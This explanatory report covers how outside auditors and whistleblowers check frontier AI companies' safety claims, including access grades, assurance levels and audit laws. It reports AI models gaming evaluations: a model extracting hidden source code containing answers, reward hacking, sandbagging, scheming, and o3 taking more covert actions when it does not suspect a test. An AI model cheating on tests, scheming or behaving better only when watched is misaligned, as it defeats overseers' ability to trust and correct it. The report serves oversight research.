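# Whistleblowing and audit independence at AI companies: how outside auditors gain access to systems

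## What AI auditors and whistleblowers do

AI auditors are outside organisations that check what an AI company says about the safety of its systems. Whistleblowers are people who work, or used to work, for such a company and report a danger or wrongdoing they learned of through the job. The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Some laws define frontier developers by the computing power they used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and counts general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best as frontier.

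Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, or announces that it closely monitors the AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) that write its code. Outsiders have only the product and the announcement. The company holds the evidence for either claim, which includes the model itself, all the test results (even those left out of the announcement), the logs of what the agents did, and the messages in which staff argued about whether to go ahead.

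Publishing everything would solve this, but some details would help criminals get around a model's safeguards, some are trade secrets, and many mean little to non-experts. Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts should examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that other people can rely on, much as financial auditors do with a firm's accounts.

### Tests, evaluations and audits

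An audit is an outside check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. It uses non-public information where the check needs it. People also use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at a model, including an evaluation. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as how well it finds security flaws or how often it lies about its own work. It can supply evidence for an audit, but even an excellent evaluation is not an audit by itself.

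Testing starts inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says internal teams bring deep knowledge of their systems, while outsiders bring independent methods and a fresh perspective. But internal teams also work for a firm that wants to ship its product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety staff to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

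In a commissioned evaluation, the company invites outsiders in and sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes in some detail how the company has done this since GPT-4. Some outside teams apply their own methods to an early copy of a model, while others review the company's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise it instead, and changed the procedure in response. A third group, made up of subject experts, tries the model on realistic tasks from their field and scores how much it helps. All the evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay them regardless of their findings, though some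 decline the money, and it reviews and approves what they publish.

A full audit requires more work from both the auditor and the organisation, because the auditor examines the organisation's records and decisions as well as its model. In January 2026 such audits were still mostly an aspiration. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which grade how much confidence an audit can support, and place the best existing practice at the lowest level.

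Government bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues they found safety problems that the developers then addressed. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testing particularly useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise, and government testers can presumably contribute most there. A government test is an evaluation rather than an audit unless it measures the company against a standard.

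### The main evaluators, and what METR says it is

Three private organisations come up often. METR (pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce investigates incidents and builds software for analysing how AI agents behave.

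Outsiders call METR an auditor more readily than they do other groups, but METR has objected to the label. Its team tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude before release, while it was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR later stated that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations, and its reasons cover much of what an audit would have required. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence the release. The team's access was also too limited, because it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses) and never had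 the version that OpenAI released. METR said its top priority was the science of evaluation, which governments or other auditors could then use.

By June 2026, access had improved greatly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final version, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR reported that OpenAI's review of the text changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

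### What an evaluator can look at

As training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it consists of, the company saves copies called checkpoints and eventually releases something close to the last one. Earlier checkpoints let an evaluator see when a behaviour first appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) goes on. An evaluator could not see this drift from the finished model alone. Apollo Research has therefore proposed that outsiders examine whole training runs, including the reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

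Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies often keep the unedited text, called the raw chain of thought, from ordinary users. OpenAI has given it to several outside evaluators because it can expose sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose when it detects a test. The text is good evidence only while the model has no incentive to disguise what it writes. A model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions, so METR views it favourably that OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought.

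Evaluators sort access to the model itself into three grades:

- With black-box access they see only what goes in and what comes out, like any customer.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. An evaluator could then notice that a model which refused a dangerous request came very close to complying.
- White-box access opens up the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while it works on an input.

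Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for the deepest grade of access because it lets an evaluator study why a model behaved as it did, which gives more confidence in a claim that the model is safe. But all three terms describe access to a model. An evaluator could have all of the model's weights and still know nothing about the company's logs, its internal rules or the people who apply them.

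### From finished models to work inside companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release, through an external interface. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust.

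Interpreting the misbehaviour was harder. METR found it mildly reassuring that the cheating was so overt, and that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of its own, because a company that catches crude misconduct would probably catch worse. If a later model is caught misbehaving less, it could be behaving better or it could have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

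Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the procedures around the model. A test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. The UK institute AISI has described testing at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model in training overtakes the previous best or when a company connects new tools to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that assessors should work inside developers because the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

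Auditing practice changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, after company leaders pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive it. The stated aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

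OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the four groups but also thought the terms fell short. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, and an employee would normally have more.

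Evaluators also still do lighter reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by METR staff, relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report. It appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access. Readers can therefore tell very little from an evaluator's name on a document about how much the evaluator saw.

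### What auditors know and what insiders know

A whistleblower may be a current or former employee or contractor, and may take a concern to a manager, a regulator or the press. The law forbids employers to punish people for some of these reports, which are known as protected disclosures. Whether a report is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

Insiders and auditors have nearly opposite weaknesses. An auditor brings a method and, often, experience of several companies to compare. But the auditor sees only what the agreement covers, for the weeks it lasts, and can hardly request a document without knowing it exists. Staff are there all year, and they know which test the team quietly dropped and who objected. But most of them see only one part of a large organisation and may misread it, they risk losing their salary, and outsiders can't easily judge whether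 they are right. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of their doubts, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues give for bringing in outsiders.

Interviews with staff should join the two kinds of knowledge, and sometimes do, but they come with conditions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if the company formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

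An AI company might claim that its monitoring covers all internal use. Typically, a second AI model reads the record of what each agent did, along with its raw chain of thought, and passes suspicious cases to a person. OpenAI at one point said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

Users of the company's products can learn almost nothing about whether anyone monitors the agents it runs on its own systems, even if they find that the public model behaves perfectly.

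A contracted evaluator with access to the finished model is not much better placed to check the company's claim about monitoring coverage. The evaluator can test whether the model misbehaves and ask the company about coverage, but the company's reply only repeats the claim in more detail. Coverage is the share of all agent activity that the monitor can reach. The total is difficult to count because it requires a list of every way in which anyone at the company can start an agent. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that outsiders with deep access attempted such an estimate at OpenAI in October 2026 and concluded that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. That does not refute the 99.9%, since the two figures cover different traffic at different times, but it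 shows how much a coverage figure depends on what the company includes in "all" agent activity.

An engineer at the company might know within a minute that the claim that all agents are monitored is false, having started agents that morning from a script the monitor doesn't cover. One such case refutes the claim but doesn't show what proportion of agents go unmonitored, and the engineer may have no way to find out whether such scripts are rare or half the department uses one. The engineer may also know whether anybody had already pointed out the gap and what the answer was, which an auditor couldn't learn from any log.

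## How much access an audit needs

To check whether a company monitors all of its agents, an auditor can manage without the model's weights. To check whether the model would ever sabotage the monitoring, the auditor needs the model itself, probably for thousands of runs, and perhaps its activations too. "Full access" is therefore hard to define, and hard to justify to a company, until the auditor knows what the audit is for. A sensible order is:

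1. State the claim that the audit will check.
2. Choose how confident the conclusion has to be.
3. List the access, data, computing power and time that this confidence requires.

### Stating the claim

Apollo Research designs embedded evaluations to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The claims are that training gave the model no incentive for subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it in internal use, and that someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

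An auditor needs different evidence to check each of these claims. To check what training encouraged, the auditor would need training data and reward signals. To check internal use, they would need logs and some idea of what the logs leave out. To find out whether subversive reasoning would go unnoticed, they might write some, insert it into the records and see whether the monitor reacts. Apollo Research is examining all four areas in its pilot at OpenAI.

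An audit claim should also name the system, its settings and the date of the test, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. The company may change the tools, filters or instructions around a model after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request made in one conversation but help when someone splits it across several. A company may also guard its public product well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

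### Catching a rare behaviour

Suppose a company claims that its model never tampers with its own logs, but the model does so once in every 10,000 runs. How many runs would an auditor need to examine to catch it?

If a behaviour has probability p of appearing in one run, the chance that it does not appear in any of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.0001, an auditor has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour in 1,000 runs and a 63% chance in 10,000. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 runs.

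An auditor who sees no instances of a behaviour in 1,000 runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. The audit would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but at a company that runs a million agent tasks a week, it would occur about a hundred times a week.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that whoever reads the results recognises the behaviour every time. If the reader misses half the cases, the auditor needs about 60,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and this assumption has become the least reliable over time.

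Deeper access can sometimes replace many of the runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that word probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples. If the behaviour comes down to one word, such as "yes" where the model should answer "no", the evaluator can read a probability of 0.0001 directly instead of running the model until the behaviour occurs. But an agent that works for hours makes hundreds of choices, and no single word's probability gives the chance that they add up to tampering. The company's own logs may be the better source in such cases, since they may already hold millions of runs.

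### The four assurance levels

The calculation gives a confidence figure for one narrow claim. Most claims about a company have no such figure, so Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits using their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table lists the main requirements of each level. Each level includes the access given at the levels before it.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
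|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with its reasoning, its word probabilities and filters that the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
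| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, across all infrastructure; hardware checks; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

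The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor relies on the company's claims. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts them and can conclude something like "in three weeks of testing we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal that the company published only the flattering ones. The auditor also checks that the model being audited is the one customers use, by comparing statistical signatures of the outputs from each.

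At AAL-3 the auditor watches major decisions as they happen, and any certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. The auditor also tracks where the company's computing power went, which is called compute accounting. A large unexplained amount could have gone to an undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, auditors assume that the company is trying hard to cheat. They would take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer bounties to insiders who report unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

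If a company claims to monitor all its agents, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly be repeating the company's written statement. An AAL-2 auditor could compare a sample of logs with what engineers say in interviews. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the monitored activity with the total computing power in use and ask about any difference.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year. If each of the 30,000 runs in the calculation were a long agent task costing $10, that one test would cost $300,000, the low end of the AAL-1 estimate. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of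 the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 during 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but AAL-2 has other requirements too.

A high level means that the auditor is confident in the audit's findings, which may be that the safeguards are terrible. The scheme rests on analogies with financial auditing, aviation and arms control. Nobody has yet counted how many errors AI audits catch at each level, so the grades are more useful for showing readers what an audit left unchecked than for measuring how reliable it was.

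### Model access, information and time

AALs grade an audit's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues instead grade what the evaluator receives, which they divide into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Their grades apply only to tests of dangerous capabilities.

For the model itself, they use the familiar categories of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but specify what each includes. Black-box access can include checkpoints, the raw chain of thought, the ability to switch off safety filters, and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and a limited view of activations. White-box access adds full activations, gradients (which measure how changing each weight would change the output), and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator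 specifies.

Terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" have no standard definition. Brundage and colleagues put raw word scores under black-box access in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues put them under grey-box access, even though the two papers came out in the same month and share some authors. Anyone drafting an access request should therefore list the specific items they need rather than use these labels.

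The information covers four subjects, and for each of them a company can disclose a little or a lot:

- On training data, it might only list the topics it excluded, or it might let evaluators query the datasets under supervision.
- On deployment, it might share the standing instructions that the model receives, or the full design of the software that turns the model into an agent.
- On its own tests, it might answer yes-or-no questions, or hand over complete reports and transcripts.
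- On safeguards, it might list them, or let evaluators test each filter separately and see the threshold at which it blocks a request.

Without such information, evaluators can misread their results. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, its instructions may forbid the answer, or it may be failing on purpose. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but the transcript may look much the same in all three cases.

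Time is often the scarcest resource in an audit. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators generally reuse existing tests and find the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. They ask for at least 20 business days, the figure in the EU's Code of Practice. A longer test causes delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, until the evaluator's copy no longer matches the one it releases.

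Good test material can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal says that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying information about ten flaws could cost more than an entire AAL-1 audit. When Canal raised the problem with one frontier company, the company replied that its model could search the open internet for flaws instead.

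Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three Access Levels. AL1 provides black-box access, fairly basic information and 20 business days, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, safety filter responses and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. It might suit a significantly more capable model, and Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly within companies' reach. AL3 adds full activations and gradients, the contents of the training data, complete internal reports and more than 20 days. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on openly available models but not on closed ones.

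The AL and AAL scales do not correspond. Even AL3 gives an auditor almost no information about who makes which decisions or whether staff follow the rules, so an audit with that access could still reach only AAL-1 on most questions about the company.

Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. An evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design, and a list of ways around the safety filters would be dangerous if it leaked. But evaluators can use white-box methods without receiving a copy of the model, either through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers or by working on site. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for going deeper than black-box testing, and set out the security measures that remote evaluations would need.

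Evaluators also need to protect their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that a company that sees a private set of test questions may spoil it for later use. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor where the company's model and the evaluator's test can be run together without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in real use.

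### Can data or computing power replace access?

If a company refuses one kind of access, an auditor might accept more of another kind. Charnock and colleagues think this works only partly. Access to word probabilities can make up for having somewhat less time, but they doubt that even a full description of the training data would let a black-box evaluator find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves.

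Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off. They built simulated auditors, small neural networks known as probes. A probe receives whatever an auditor could see of the model under audit, and produces a verdict. The researchers trained probes on examples where they knew the right answer, then scored them on examples the probes had not seen. They varied three resources:

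- Access started with the model's final answer alone, then added its raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the layer nearest the output.
- Data was the number of queries to the model or, for lies, the number of transcripts.
- Computing power was the size of the probe, counted in parameters, its adjustable numbers.

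Researchers ran each combination of access and data 64 times with different random starting points, then drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well. Where a curve connects high access and little data to low access and a lot of data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
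| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

**Fairness.** The classifiers took five numbers, one of which marked group membership, and output yes or no. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes". To test the probes on a wide range of gaps, the researchers trained some classifiers to shrink the gap and others to widen it. Larger probes cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries cut it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough answers has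 nearly all the information needed to estimate it.

In the manipulated answers scenario, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers picked a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same strength. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

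Probes that saw only the final yes or no scored about 0.50, no matter how much data or computing power they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains traces of the input that later layers have lost. These gains bring the average score across all budgets, including the smallest, to roughly 0.7, so even full access did not make the average auditor reliable. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model. A developer prepared to fake an answer might also fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues consider that harder, but catching it would take a capable probe and many samples to compare.

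The language models' transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

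Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts were a fairly good substitute for this access. Probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, compared with 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when transcripts were plentiful.

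The benefit of full access varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Mistral was also the only model on which extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on Gemma would give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The researchers then tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something after the user admits to a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, where a model under similar pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. Adding more transcripts often made the results worse, apparently because the probes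 were learning features specific to one kind of lie. I would weigh this result most heavily, because an auditor looking for deception in a new model cannot know in advance what form it will take.

The study has several limitations. It trained its probes on labelled examples, but no auditor of a frontier model has thousands of labelled cases of real scheming. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, and most of the lies were told on instruction. The contour maps show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by test score, which inflates every combination's score. But a better method might get more out of the same resources, so the scores are not an upper limit.

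"Computing power" is the term that needs the most careful reading, because in these experiments it meant the size of a small probe. In a real evaluation it mostly means running a huge model many times, as in the 30,000 runs above, and the study doesn't show whether that is worth paying for. The study also didn't vary access to documents, logs, weights or training data. It suggests using the same method for those, but until somebody does, auditors can only guess at the trade-offs that matter most in a frontier audit.

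### Models that recognise tests

In 2024, Apollo Research argued for white-box access as a way to explain a model's outputs. By 2026, outputs had become less trustworthy because models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo, described a rise in awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

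The sample-size calculation gives too low a number if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model tampers with its logs once in 10,000 runs, but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test nine times out of ten. Its rate under testing drops to one in 100,000, and the auditor now needs about 300,000 runs. If it always suspects a test, no number of runs is enough. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should plan for models that understand their situation and reason strategically about it, and that game theory can help expose weak reasoning in a company's safety case.

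Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In joint work with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of o3. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

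An auditor who reads a model's chain of thought can see that it suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that down. In tests of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written suspicion in 0.8% of cases, but tools that interpret activations found signs of unwritten suspicion in 6.5%. Using a newer tool that translates activations into text, it found such signs 16% of the time. These tools can be wrong, and the percentages don't all measure the same thing. Still, an evaluator with access only to the written reasoning would have missed most of what Anthropic found with its tools.

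Apollo asks for raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also asks for steering, a technique that changes a model's activations as it runs. Anthropic used steering to suppress the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. Apollo doesn't insist that outsiders get all this access everywhere. If a company's own testers relied on some form of access, Apollo says outside testers should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule seems reasonable, since a company can hardly call a method useless after relying on it.

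The evidence is mixed on how much access to activations would help. Apollo argues that training can more easily teach a model to write innocent text than remove the signals inside it. But the probes tested on unfamiliar lies had access to activations and still scored 0.67, and Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which white-box deception detectors beat black-box ones only slightly. They also cite stronger evidence in favor of access, from an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective and a team with only an interface did not. White-box access lets evaluators run experiments that are otherwise impossible, and it seems safer to value it for those than to expect a dependable lie detector.

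IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* agrees that independent evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests. It adds that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read at all, which would make even the easiest of these checks impossible.

### Testing during training

Hobbhahn told Axios that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that some of the evidence may also be gone by the time a model is ready for release.

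A scheming model can hide in its final version only if it is skilled enough to misbehave when nobody can catch it and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier in training, the model might have been less skilled or easier to understand, and an evaluator with access to a checkpoint from that stage could have caught it. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would develop in this order. Scheming might not be visible at any stage, in which case testing during training would fail too.

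Each of the proposal's three parts exposes different secrets. In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test intermediate versions of the model without seeing the training data. They look for signs such as power-seeking, or playing along with training in order to protect a goal.

In a data inspection, auditors examine what the model learned from, including its practice tasks, its attempts at them and the rewards it received. Scheming in an artificial test is worrying, but scheming that was rewarded during real training is worse, because training will have reinforced it. Auditors can tell the two apart only by checking the training records.

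A process review covers the developer's own decisions. When a model starts cheating, the developer may repair the faulty task and restart from an earlier point, or add examples of good behaviour to mask the problem. Each fix can be sensible on its own, but if staff keep adjusting the training until the reasoning looks good, the result can be much the same as training against the chain of thought, even though the developer could truthfully deny having done that. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this adjustment is too much.

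Companies guard their training methods more closely than almost anything else, so Apollo distinguishes between secrets by how easily they leak. Training data is valuable only in bulk, and a company can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. An algorithm may fit in two sentences, and once an evaluator has understood it, little protects it except a confidentiality agreement. To build trust, outsiders could begin by examining an outdated training run, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. They could also write questions for an AI grader, which the company would run over its data, and receive only the scores.

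Outsiders can study a training run while it is still going on, whereas testing the finished model delays its release for as long as the test takes. Apollo doubts that companies would welcome outside help with debugging, because developers already look hard for faults that hurt the product and know their own systems far better than a visitor could. Outsiders are needed to find the faults that a developer has little commercial reason to look for. Apollo intends to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

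It suggests starting immediately with a modest arrangement in which an evaluator would send a fixed set of tests, and the developer would run them on its own checkpoints and return the results. This would reveal very little about the training method, but the evaluator couldn't follow up on anything odd and would have to trust the developer to test the right checkpoints and return every result.

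## When the law gives auditors access

An evaluator who depends on a company's consent can lose access as soon as the company withdraws it. A law could remove that risk, but by December 2026 most laws on frontier AI required companies to describe their safety work, and few required them to let an outsider check it.

The difference matters for a claim such as "we monitor all our AI agents". Under a duty to disclose, the company has to publish something about its monitoring and risks a fine if someone shows that the statement is false, but hardly anyone outside the company could show that. A duty to admit an auditor requires the company to open its records to someone whose job is to look for unmonitored agents.

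The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits nationally. The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code.

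| Law | Who it covers | Outside check and access | What becomes public | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | Under the Code, external evaluators with adequate access, with two exceptions; under the Act, the Commission can demand access for itself | Summaries where necessary | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
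| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | None | Safety framework; a report on each new model | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | None | Much the same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Yearly audit; all materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted audit report | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
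| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years | Yearly audit; materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted audit report | US attorney general and states that opt in; up to $1 million a day | Bill |
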